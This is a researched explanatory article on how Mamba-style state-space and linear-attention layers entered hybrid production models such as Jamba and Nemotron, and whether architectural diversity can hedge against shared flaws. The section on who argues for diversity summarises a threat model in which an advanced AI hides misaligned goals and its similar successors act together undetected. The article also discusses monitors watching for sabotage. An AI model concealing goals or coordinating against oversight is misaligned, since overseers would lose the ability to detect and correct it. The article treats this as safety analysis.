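# How state-space and linear-attention layers were absorbed into mainstream language models, and what that means for architectural diversity

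## State-space layers, linear attention and the case for diverse architectures

State-space models and linear attention are two closely related designs for the layers of a language model that carry information between parts of a text. Researchers developed them as more efficient substitutes for attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large language models. Interest rose after December 2023, when *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) described a state-space model that matched transformers of the same size on language. By late 2026 several developers, including NVIDIA with its Nemotron series and the Chinese teams behind Qwen and Kimi, had built such layers into large production models. In these models the new layers usually replace most of the attention layers, and much of the rest of the model is unchanged.

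This outcome is a case of absorption, in which an established developer adopts an alternative's technique inside its own stack. The stack is everything that produces and runs a model, from architecture and data to chips and the organisation itself. Absorption is relevant to AI safety. If every powerful AI system has the same design, one flaw could affect all of them at once, so some researchers want several different kinds of system in use, a policy called a diversity hedge. Whether a model built mostly from Mamba layers would serve as such a hedge depends on how much it still has in common with a transformer. Most of the public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The leading closed developers publish little about their architectures, so outsiders do not know how far they have made the same change.

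### Full attention and its costs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer passes these vectors through alternating attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos et al., 2020) notes that attention is the only part of the network that acts across the sequence. Such a part is called a sequence mixer, and a designer can replace it without changing the feed-forward layers.

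For the token at position t, an attention layer computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, each by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix of learned numbers. Loosely, the query describes the information that is useful at this position, the key describes what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the content to pass along. The output o_t is a weighted average of the values so far:

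o_t = Σ_(s ≤ t) w_(t,s) v_s, where w_(t,s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_(j ≤ t) exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here s and j run over all positions up to t, d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the dot product q_t · k_s measures how well the query at t matches the key at s. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This makes the weights positive, makes them add up to one, and exaggerates differences between scores, so a single good match can get nearly all the weight. Full attention applies this formula to every earlier token.

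Attention compares each token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, so a text of T tokens needs T(T+1)/2 comparisons. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about five billion for 100,000. This growth is quadratic, so a text a hundred times as long needs about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

Generating text also takes memory. The model produces one token at a time, and each new query uses every earlier key and value. Recomputing them at each step would waste time, so the software stores them in a KV cache. If keys and values have 128 entries each, a common size, every token adds 256 numbers to the cache of one attention head, and each layer has several heads. After 100,000 tokens, that one head has 25.6 million numbers in its cache and reads all of them to produce the next token. Many models reduce the total by sharing keys and values between heads,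 but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Gu and Dao attribute both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress the context at all.

### Linear attention as a running sum

Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided the stored list by replacing the exponential exp(q · k) with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function applied to each vector separately. This split lets the layer add up the products of keys and values first and then apply the query to the total, rather than comparing the query with each key before adding up the values. Because the total does not depend on the query, the layer can keep it as a running sum.

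In the compact notation of Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, which leaves out φ and the division by the sum of weights, linear attention reads:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T, o_t = S_t q_t

S_t is the state after token t, a d-by-d table of numbers that starts at zero. The superscript T turns the column k_t into a row, so v_t k_t^T is also a d-by-d table. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the value v_t times the j-th entry of the key k_t. Each token adds one such table to the state, and multiplying the state by the query gives the output.

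With d = 128, the state has 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the KV cache holds for 64 tokens, and it never grows. Every step takes the same amount of computation, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported performance close to that of ordinary transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. They also pointed out that the function φ that would reproduce the softmax exactly has infinitely many dimensions, so no state of finite size can do everything full attention does.

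### From S4 to Mamba

State-space models reached nearly the same formula from another direction. Control engineers have long described machines and signals by a hidden state that changes over time under linear rules. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned this into a neural-network layer called S4. In its step-by-step form, an input number x_t updates a state vector h_t, and the layer reads an output y_t from it:

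h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t, y_t = C h_t

The matrix A governs how the old state carries over, B how the input enters, and C how the output leaves. The layer derives A and B from a continuous-time equation and a step size. All three matrices stay the same at every position, so each output is a sum of past inputs with weights that depend only on how long ago each input came. This operation is a convolution, and a computer can calculate it for the whole text at once. A developer can therefore train S4 in parallel and still generate text with the recurrence, which takes little compute. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of this family, reports that training compute grows as N log N for a sequence of length N, against N² for attention.

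S4 and its relatives did well on audio and on tests with very long inputs, and less well on text. Gu and Dao explained the weakness with a small task, selective copying. The model must later reproduce a few tokens that are scattered at random distances among tokens it should ignore. Weights that depend only on distance cannot separate the two kinds of token, because they differ in content.

They computed B, C and the step size from the current token, so that each token affects how much of it enters the state and how much of the old state remains. This change, which they called selection, meant the layer could no longer be computed as a convolution, the method that had made training fast. They therefore wrote a program that runs the recurrence while keeping the enlarged state in the graphics chip's fastest memory. In their own tests, the three-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice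 its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. The Mamba network had no attention and no separate feed-forward layers, which made it a complete alternative to the transformer, at least in principle and at a few billion parameters.

### Mamba-2 and the overlap with attention

Six months later the same two researchers showed how near the alternative stood to the original. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, restricted the matrix A to a single number, which multiplies the entire state. In the notation of linear attention, the resulting Mamba-2 layer is:

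S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T, o_t = S_t q_t

The only new symbol is a_t, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from token t. This number, called the decay, is the share of the old state that the layer keeps at that step. If a_t stays at 0.99, about 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens, compared with less than 0.003% if it stays at 0.9. Because a_t varies with the input, the layer can learn to keep its state through irrelevant text and clear it when the subject changes. If a_t is always 1, the formula is plain linear attention.

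The equivalence becomes visible when one writes out what the state contains at step t:

o_t = Σ_(s ≤ t) (a_(s+1) × … × a_t) (q_t · k_s) v_s

This sum has the form of attention. It takes the dot product of the query with each key up to the current token, multiplies it by a product of decays instead of applying a softmax, and uses the result to weight the values. (For the current token, s = t, the product of decays is 1.) Computing the sum directly takes time quadratic in the sequence length, while running the recurrence takes linear time and gives the same result. So a state-space model restricted to one decay number per step computes the same function as linear attention with a decaying weight on older tokens. Dao and Gu named this relation state space duality, and noted that it covers certain kinds of attention but not the softmax attention that transformers use.

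The practical gain came from combining the two calculations. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, which the quadratic form does and a step-by-step recurrence does not. Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks, uses the quadratic form inside each chunk and passes the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu found this two to eight times as fast as Mamba's core routine. It matched the speed of a highly optimised implementation of softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. The method slightly reduces what the layer can express, but a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters still outperformed Pythia-6.9B, a research transformer with more than twice as many parameters, trained on the same dataset.

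Dao and Gu also wrote that a major obstacle to new architectures was an ecosystem of tools tailored to transformers. The duality let them borrow from those tools. They gave Mamba-2 several heads, as attention has, and rearranged the block so that engineers could split it across chips as they already split transformers. These changes made the layer easier to adopt but also more like a transformer layer. Later designs such as Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen uses, and Kimi Delta Attention keep the decaying state and refine how each token writes to it. "Recurrent layer" is a convenient name for both linear-attention and state-space layers, since the duality has left little reason to distinguish them.

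### What a fixed-size state loses

A fixed-size state has to lose information as the text gets longer. In plain linear attention, reading the state with a query q returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of q and its key. Suppose keys have two entries and the layer has stored v_1 under the key (1, 0) and v_2 under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns exactly v_1, because the second key is at right angles to it. If the layer then stores v_3 under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns v_1 + 0.6 v_3. In d dimensions, at most d keys can all be at right angles to one another, so storing more makes some mixing unavoidable. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, call this interference the central failure mode that newer variants try to repair. Decay reduces it by clearing old entries, but the information in those entries is lost.

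No update rule can remove the limit entirely, because a state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. Once there are more possible texts than that, at least two must produce the same state. A model that has only the state to go on will continue both in the same way, even if the task is to repeat the text word for word. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this type, showing that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are too long. Among the trained language models it compares, transformers are far better at copying and at retrieving facts from the prompt. Ordinary prose is repetitive enough to compress well, so the loss may not show in a summary, but it matters for a serial number, an exact quotation or a variable name in a long program.

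That weakness is the usual reason for building a hybrid model, which uses recurrent layers for most sequence mixing and keeps some attention layers. A 3:1 layer ratio means three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The attention layers can look up individual tokens in their cache. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, points out that hybrids slow the cache's growth but don't stop it, and that their recurrent layers still compress earlier context.

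Qiao and colleagues tested how full-attention layers and other layers divide the work in small hybrids with a 1:1 ratio of the two. They took trained models and limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Performance on long texts fell sharply when they limited full attention, but almost nothing changed when they limited the other layers, including recurrent ones. In a second experiment, they hid a fact in a long text and checked, layer by layer, whether a simple classifier could recover it from the model's internal vectors. Nearly all the gains in recovery came at attention layers in the middle of the network.

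If this holds in large models, a hybrid relies on attention, as a transformer does, to find something far back in a text, however many of its other layers are new. The models in these two experiments had about 100 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, and half their layers were attention. A production model with three or more recurrent layers for each attention layer has a smaller share of attention and may have learned to use its recurrent state more.

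### Who argues for diversity

Most arguments for variety in AI concern something other than network architecture. The most developed literature is about algorithmic monoculture, the use of a single algorithm for every decision of a certain type, such as screening job applicants. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, Rishi Bommasani and others have warned that anyone the shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Farming offers a comparison, since a pest that destroys one crop species does less harm where farmers have planted several. Computer-security researchers have made the same comparison for networks of machines that run the same software.

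Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that these warnings mostly fail. Raghavan himself co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with Jon Kleinberg, one of the works that the critics build on. The main counter-argument is that monoculture may change who goes without a job but does not raise the number who do. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is similarly reassuring about its own model of a hiring market, in which the loss of overall welfare has a firm upper bound.

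This reply does not carry over well to safety because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if each firm hired everyone above a certain score, an applicant would have better chances with many different algorithms, but they set this case aside because it assumes extra jobs. A safety check resembles that case. When two monitoring systems check the same log for signs of sabotage, the number of undetected attempts is not fixed, and adding a second monitor with different blind spots can lower it.

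They take more seriously another objection, that a group of different algorithms, like a crowd of independent guessers, pools more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They reply that one could package the group into a single ensemble that does at least as well, though they doubt this is practical. This reply still leaves much of the case for diverse architectures intact, because someone must first build the different algorithms.

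In AI safety, Evan Hubinger raised the issue in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a forum post about the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. *Homogeneity*, a short entry on the same theme, quotes his distinction between a world with many copies of one AI and a world with many AIs from very different training regimes. He cares most about alignment, meaning whether the systems pursue the goals their makers intended, and he expects similar systems to be aligned or misaligned together. If the first advanced system hides bad goals and nobody notices, its successors probably share them, and they could all wait and act at once, with no earlier, smaller incident to alert anyone. He concludes that developers must get the first system right. He also thinks similar systems should cooperate more easily, which would make destructive conflict between AIs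 less likely.

A commenter objected that "homogeneous" is meaningless unless one specifies in what respect. The commenter expected future systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a general model to a task, and thought that alignment depended heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a general system doesn't change its underlying goals, so its alignment depends on the training that creates it.

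According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), Hector Zenil and co-authors argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values that keep one another in check. They prompted language models to adopt different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and then pressed them towards extreme positions. Commercial models resisted the pressure but were harder to correct once they had gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to sway and produced a wider range of views. The systems differed in prompts, values and developers' policies, but the experiment did not vary architecture while holding everything else fixed.

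Ben Goertzel, a veteran advocate of research on general intelligence, does argue for other architectures, but on grounds of capability. According to Fast Company Middle East, he objects that transformers cannot keep learning from new experience after training. The article adds that so much money is at stake in scaling up existing models that laboratories have little room to invest seriously in fundamentally different approaches, which matters for any attempt to hedge across architectures.

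The argument for architectural diversity as a hedge is roughly that a serious flaw might arise from the transformer design itself, such as a class of inputs that reliably disrupts softmax attention. A system without that design might escape the flaw and, if capable enough, could take over the work or expose it. Each step is plausible but not established. The argument also requires the two systems to fail on different occasions.

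### How much independence a hedge needs

Take two systems that each fail on a fraction p of occasions, and let r be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The probability that both fail on the same occasion is

P(both fail) = p² + r p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both systems fail if their failures are independent. The second is the covariance of the two failures, which is their correlation r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event. With p = 0.1, both systems fail on 1% of occasions if r = 0, on 5.5% if r = 0.5 and on 10% if r = 1. When r = 1, the second system gives no extra protection because it fails whenever the first does. The table includes a rarer kind of failure for comparison.

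| Each system fails | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1% |

In the lower row, where failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be under independence. Disasters are rare, so a hedge against them needs systems that are very nearly independent. A moderate difference between two systems does help, but much less than full independence, which would reduce the probability of a joint failure to p².

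Diversity reduces the chance that both systems fail, which helps when one working system is enough, as with a backup or a second monitor. But it also raises the chance that at least one fails, so it is the wrong remedy when each system can do serious harm by itself. The chance of at least one failure is 2p minus the joint probability given by the formula. With p = 0.1, it is 10% for two systems that always fail together and 19% for two independent ones.

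### Where two systems can differ

Researchers have to measure r because they cannot derive it from a layer's equations. It will differ from one kind of failure to another, because flaws enter a model at different points. The table separates six levels at which two systems may be alike or different. Mixture of experts, in the second row, splits feed-forward layers into many parts and uses only a few for each token.

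| Level | What can differ | Example of a flaw that likeness at this level would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mixer | Full attention, recurrent layers, or a hybrid with some layer ratio | Inputs that disrupt one way of moving information between tokens |
| Remainder of the network | Feed-forward layers, mixture of experts, the method of splitting text into tokens | Erratic behaviour on rare tokens |
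| Training data | Web text, books, code, text written by other models | The same falsehoods or the same planted documents |
| Training and post-training methods | The first training on raw text, then fine-tuning and learning from rewards | A reward that favours answers which merely look right |
| Software and chips | Libraries, numerical formats, processors | A numerical error in a widely used routine |
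| Organisation | Staff, incentives, test procedures, release decisions | A danger that no one on the team thought to test for |

The original Mamba differed from a transformer at the first two levels. A hybrid that puts Mamba-2 layers between ordinary attention and feed-forward layers differs mainly at the first, and only partly. Such a model might well escape a flaw of softmax attention that does damage in every layer, but it has no evident protection against a faulty reward or a poisoned dataset. Hubinger and his commenter disagreed about pretraining and fine-tuning, which both belong to the data and training levels. If either of them is right about where alignment comes from, a developer could replace every attention layer in a model without changing its alignment much.

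## Jamba: a start-up mixes Mamba with attention

In March 2024, about four months after the Mamba paper, the Tel Aviv start-up AI21 Labs released Jamba, a large general-purpose model built with Mamba layers, and let anyone download the weights. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as the first production-grade hybrid of attention and a state-space model. Earlier hybrids were smaller, and the most ambitious of them, the seven-billion-parameter StripedHyena, lagged behind an attention-only model of similar size. Jamba has 52 billion parameters, uses about 12 billion of them for each token, and accepts texts of up to 256K (262,144) tokens.

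### Inside a Jamba block

Jamba has 32 layers, arranged in four identical blocks of eight. Lieber and colleagues count a sequence mixer and the feed-forward network after it as one layer. In each block, the mixer is full attention in one layer and Mamba in the other seven. AI21 therefore kept the transformer's alternation of mixing and feed-forward steps, which the original Mamba network had dropped, but replaced attention with Mamba in 28 of the 32 layers.

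Every second layer has a mixture of experts in place of an ordinary feed-forward network. Each mixture contains 16 experts, and a small component called a router picks two of them for each token, so the model uses only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters at a time. AI21 chose these numbers so that the whole model, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. The design closely resembles Mixtral, a transformer from the French company Mistral that uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time. Mixtral became the main point of comparison for Jamba.

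Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so transformers usually add explicit information about each token's position. Jamba does not. When Lieber and colleagues added RoPE, the most common method, to a 1.3-billion-parameter version, the results were similar. They presume that the Mamba layers, which process tokens in order, already supply this information to the attention layers above them.

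The second change introduced a new problem. Versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained smoothly, but at full size the training error repeatedly jumped. The team traced the jumps to very large numbers inside the Mamba layers and stopped them by adding a step that rescales those numbers. A hybrid can thus have faults from its recurrent layers as well as any from attention.

### What pure Mamba could not do

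To choose the design, AI21 ran matched comparisons between small models with the same size, data and training recipe but different mixers. The "pure Mamba" models also had feed-forward layers, so they differed from the transformers only in the mixer. The table shows results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens. The first column of scores averages several standard tests, and the other three are individual tests on which pure Mamba did badly.

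| Sequence mixers | Average of standard tests | IMDB | QuAC | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 36.4 | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba only | 36.1 | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid, 7:1 | 37.2 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

Pure Mamba almost matched pure attention on the average score and predicted ordinary web text equally well. The hybrid was slightly better than both. A 3:1 hybrid did no better than the 7:1 version, so AI21 chose the 7:1 version, which needed less compute. With seven billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training, the hybrid again had the highest average, at 36.6, followed by attention at 36.1 and Mamba at 35.3. These gaps are small, and attention beat the hybrid by 0.9 points on one test at that size, WinoGrande.

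The gap on IMDB is much larger. In this test the model must label a film review "Positive" or "Negative" after a few examples in the prompt. Pure Mamba scored about as well as chance. The researchers found that its answers included "Very Good", "Funny", "Bad" and "3/10". Some of these are reasonable verdicts on a film, so the model had apparently captured some of the review's meaning, but it had failed to infer from the examples that only two labels were allowed.

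Lieber and colleagues suspect a weakness in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Earlier research on transformers had linked this ability to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier point in the text resembling the current one and favour whatever came next there. In the film test, the prompt ends with "Sentiment:". An induction head at that colon can look back to the same place after each example review, find "Positive" or "Negative", and make those words more likely as the answer.

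Pure Mamba has no attention heads, and the researchers conjecture that it therefore has trouble learning to do this. In a small hybrid with three attention layers, they found 12 heads that behaved as expected, spread across all three. They show one of these heads at work on a review that the hybrid labelled correctly and pure Mamba did not. They rightly call this evidence anecdotal. A stronger test would disable the 12 heads and check whether the odd answers return.

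If the conjecture is right, Mamba seems to lack transformers' tendency to learn copying from ordinary text. This problem differs from the memory limit of a fixed-size state, because two label words take up very little room, and Lieber and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba can learn to copy when trained specifically to do so. Three attention layers out of 24 were enough to restore that tendency.

The pure Mamba and attention models had the same data and training and nearly equal average scores, but the difference in mixer made them fail on different tasks. This is some evidence that architecture can lower the correlation between failures, as the diversity hedge requires. But the difference disappeared when AI21 added a little attention, and commercial developers will nearly always want to remove such a weakness. Pure Mamba also wouldn't have been a useful backup to a transformer, because a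 backup has to succeed where the transformer fails. Pure Mamba failed where attention succeeded, and in these comparisons it never beat attention by more than a few tenths of a point.

### The memory saving

AI21's commercial reason for using Mamba was the KV cache. Its size is

cache bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Lieber and colleagues report that Jamba's cache takes 4 GB at full length, with two bytes per number, but they do not give the number or size of the heads. *Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, 2024), AI21's paper on the next generation, reports that a larger model has 8 key-value heads, 64 query heads and token vectors with 8,192 entries, which implies a head size of 8,192 / 64 = 128.

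With 8 heads of size 128, one attention layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token. Over 262,144 tokens, that is 1,073,741,824 bytes, or exactly one binary gigabyte, so Jamba's four attention layers need 4 GB. This matches the published figure, so the smaller model very probably has the same head configuration. If all 32 layers used attention, the cache would take 32 GB, the figure Lieber and colleagues give for Mixtral. The fixed-size states of the Mamba layers take some further memory.

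Transformer developers had already shrunk the cache by sharing keys and values between heads. For a text of this length, the smallest Llama 2 model, which lacks this sharing, needs a 128 GB cache, while Mistral's seven-billion-parameter transformer needs 32 GB because it shares them. Jamba uses the same sharing and has fewer attention layers, which makes its cache another eight times smaller.

The practical gain was less than eightfold, because memory must also hold Jamba's weights, which take 52 GB of an 80 GB chip, and working space for the computation. On one such chip, Jamba could handle texts about twice as long as Mixtral could. On four chips, it generated output three times as fast as Mixtral with a text of 128,000 tokens, but the speeds were similar at short lengths.

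Jamba gave up little quality in exchange. It scored 67.4 against Mixtral's 70.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 59.9 against 60.4 on school mathematics. With only four attention layers, it could find a single planted statement in a text of 256K tokens. The two models effectively tied at answering questions about long documents. Lieber and colleagues report that Jamba did better on average, but the scores they list for five datasets average 0.436 for Jamba and 0.434 for Mixtral. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the two companies used different training data.

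### Jamba 1.5 and later models

In August 2024 AI21 scaled up the design. Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active, in nine blocks of the same layout. Only nine of its 72 layers use attention. *Jamba-1.5* reports a cache of 9 GB at full context length, which matches the rule of one gigabyte per attention layer, compared with 80 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight transformer.

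AI21 also tried Mamba-2, Mamba's faster successor, but decided against it. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba-2 beat the original Mamba when neither was combined with attention, but the original did better in a hybrid. The team argues that Mamba-2's main advantage, a much larger state, matters less when nearby attention layers can collect information from the entire text. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that small hybrids rely on their attention layers to retrieve distant facts. It also suggests that improving a recurrent layer may help less in a hybrid than in a model without attention. AI21's paper also cites NVIDIA's controlled study of Mamba hybrids as support for a ratio near 7:1.

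The larger model did best on long inputs. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding several planted facts or tracing a chain of variables, its score fell only from 96.7 at 4,000 tokens to 93.9 at 256,000. Llama 3.1 70B started at almost the same score but fell to 66.6 at 128,000 tokens. Architecture may not be the whole reason, because AI21 trained its models in a separate phase with a high proportion of long documents. On ordinary tests, Jamba 1.5 Large was somewhat weaker than its rivals, scoring 80.0 on MMLU against 83.6 for Llama 3.1 70B.

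Jamba 1.6 followed in March 2025. Later that year, AI21 introduced a reasoning model and advertised its speed and low memory use, according to Verdict's *Nvidia in talks to buy Israel’s AI21 Labs for up to $3bn*.

### How much of the stack was new

The table describes Jamba at each of the six levels at which two AI systems can differ. It combines details of the two generations from Lieber and colleagues and *Jamba-1.5*.

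| Level | New or separate in Jamba | Shared with transformers of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mixer | Mamba in seven of every eight layers, no explicit positions | Softmax attention in the remaining layer |
| Remainder of the network | Very little | Feed-forward layers, mixture of experts, a standard method of splitting text into tokens |
| Training data | AI21's own selection and filtering | Web text, books and code; in Jamba 1.5 also examples written by language models |
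| Training and post-training methods | Measures against very large internal values | Pretraining on raw text; in Jamba 1.5 also fine-tuning on example conversations |
| Software and chips | AI21's in-house training software | NVIDIA H100 chips and, for running the model, the open-source program vLLM |
| Organisation | A separate company with its own staff | Some of the same investors as other AI developers |

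Jamba was new only at the first level, and even there it kept some attention. *Jamba-1.5* reports that the feed-forward layers, including the experts, contain over 90% of the larger model's weights, which leaves less than 10% for all the sequence mixers, both Mamba and attention. Share of weights does not measure influence, since a few attention layers were enough to change how a small model answered the film test. Still, most of what Jamba learned is stored in components of the same type as a transformer's, and there is no obvious reason why a hybrid would avoid a fault that training introduces there.

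The fine-tuning data are another possible source of shared errors. AI21 relied heavily on synthetic examples, which it produced by prompting language models and filtering the answers. If a model that generates such examples makes a recurring error that the filters miss, a model trained on the examples can learn the same error, whatever its architecture.

### What became of AI21

Jamba added some diversity among model developers, because AI21 was an independent company that trained large models from scratch. AI21 has since stopped selling them.

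The Israeli business newspaper Globes interviewed two of AI21's founders, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen, in November 2026. The resulting article, *AI21 Labs on track at last?*, describes a company that has changed its business focus four times. Its first success was Wordtune, a program that rewrites and corrects text, but ChatGPT then offered the same service, and much more, for free. AI21 had trained its own language models since 2021, starting with the Jurassic series, and it now focused on selling such models to businesses. In 2023 investors including NVIDIA and Google valued it at $1.4 billion. But Mistral, Canada's Cohere and many others competed for the same customers, and Chinese developers began giving away capable models.

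By the end of 2025 AI21 was looking for a buyer. Verdict, citing the Israeli financial daily Calcalist, reported that NVIDIA was in advanced talks to buy the company for up to $3 billion, mainly to get its roughly 200 employees. AI21's annual revenue was then about $50 million. In January 2026 the company denied ever discussing an acquisition with NVIDIA, as Globes reported in *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks*. Days earlier its chairman and co-founder, Amnon Shashua, had told Bloomberg that the two companies were talking, but did not say about what. Globes added that NVIDIA and Google had agreed to invest $300 million in AI21, but the round was never completed.

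Another takeover attempt, apparently by the cloud company Nebius, also failed. In May 2026 AI21 dismissed 110 of its 180 employees and announced it would stop selling models, which it said "are not a sufficient source of income on their own", according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. Shashua, who had co-founded another AI company, left in June.

Nobody has bought AI21, but its work has changed. It now takes open models from other developers and trains them further on a customer's information and procedures. A press release carried by Business News This Week, *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21* (2026), describes one example. Alice, a security company, supplied training exercises, and AI21 used them to make an NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads.

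It is unclear whether AI21 still trains any model from scratch. In May it planned to keep improving its language models' algorithms, but by November the founders described that work as experience that had prepared them for the new business. They do not blame Jamba's architecture for the change. Shoham told Globes that selling models was "just not good business" and that AI21 had raised only as much money as it needed, "not ten times as much". The commercial failure is therefore weak evidence against hybrids. NVIDIA, which invests in AI21 and supplies models for its new business, has built Mamba layers into its own Nemotron series.

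## Nemotron: NVIDIA builds Mamba into its models and software

NVIDIA makes the chips used to train most large language models, and it publishes its own models under the name Nemotron. Since 2025 it has built several Nemotron models that combine Mamba-2 with attention. NVIDIA also writes much of the software for training on its chips, so its work on Mamba changed the tools available to other developers.

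### The comparison behind the design

NVIDIA based the design on a 2024 study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues), whose co-authors included Mamba's inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao. The study compared four kinds of model with about eight billion parameters each: a transformer, a pure Mamba network, a pure Mamba-2 network and a hybrid. Earlier matched comparisons had used fewer than three billion parameters and one trillion tokens. This study trained models on 1.1 trillion tokens and then on 3.5 trillion, with the same data and training settings for every design. The longer run omitted the original Mamba because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

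The table shows the average score on five common-sense tests and the score on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. Each MMLU question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25.

| Model | Training tokens | Common-sense average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6 | 29.2 |
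| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 70.7 | 53.6 |

After the shorter run, the pure models did well on common sense but barely beat guessing on MMLU. The researchers traced this to the test's usual format, which lists four answers and asks for a letter. When they removed the list and checked which answer text each model assigned the highest probability, Mamba scored 39.3, Mamba-2 38.2 and the transformer 39.2. The pure models had therefore learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter, much as AI21's pure Mamba had trouble keeping to two labels for film reviews. With three times as much training, Mamba-2 almost caught up with the transformer on the standard format.

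More training did not fix the other weakness. In a test called Phonebook, the model reads a list of names and numbers and must then give one person's number. The transformer was nearly always right up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and even after the longer training run, Mamba-2 was unreliable beyond about 1,000. Their wrong answers usually had several digits in the right places, which suggests that the fixed-size state held only an approximate copy of the list. Naming the person before showing the list helped, but errors still appeared well before 4,096 tokens.

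To design the hybrid, Waleffe and colleagues trained small models with different shares of attention layers. Prediction error was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers. The arrangement mattered little, as long as a Mamba layer came first and the attention layers were evenly spread. The final hybrid has 24 Mamba-2, 4 attention and 28 feed-forward layers. (NVIDIA counts a feed-forward layer separately, while AI21 counts it together with the mixer before it.) Its ratio of Mamba to attention layers is 6:1, close to Jamba's 7:1.

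This hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. It also solved Phonebook perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat beyond its training length. But on MMLU it trailed the transformer until both had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. A shorter experiment would have favoured the transformer on this test, which is a reason for caution about small trials of new architectures.

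The researchers also predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer when the input is long. Mamba may not be the only reason. The hybrid's KV cache is 32 times smaller because it has an eighth as many attention layers and each one stores a quarter as many keys and values. Each layer stores less because its heads share keys and values, as they do in many transformers.

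### Different mistakes on long texts

The team then trained both models further on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The two models had rather different weaknesses despite having the same data and nearly the same training, which is relevant to the diversity hedge.

| Task at 32,000 tokens | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two passages, hidden among random Wikipedia text | 48.2 | 41.9 |
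| Similar questions, hidden among passages from the same dataset | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Tracing a chain of variables | 0.35 | 79.9 |
| Extracting keywords | 53.5 | 36.5 |

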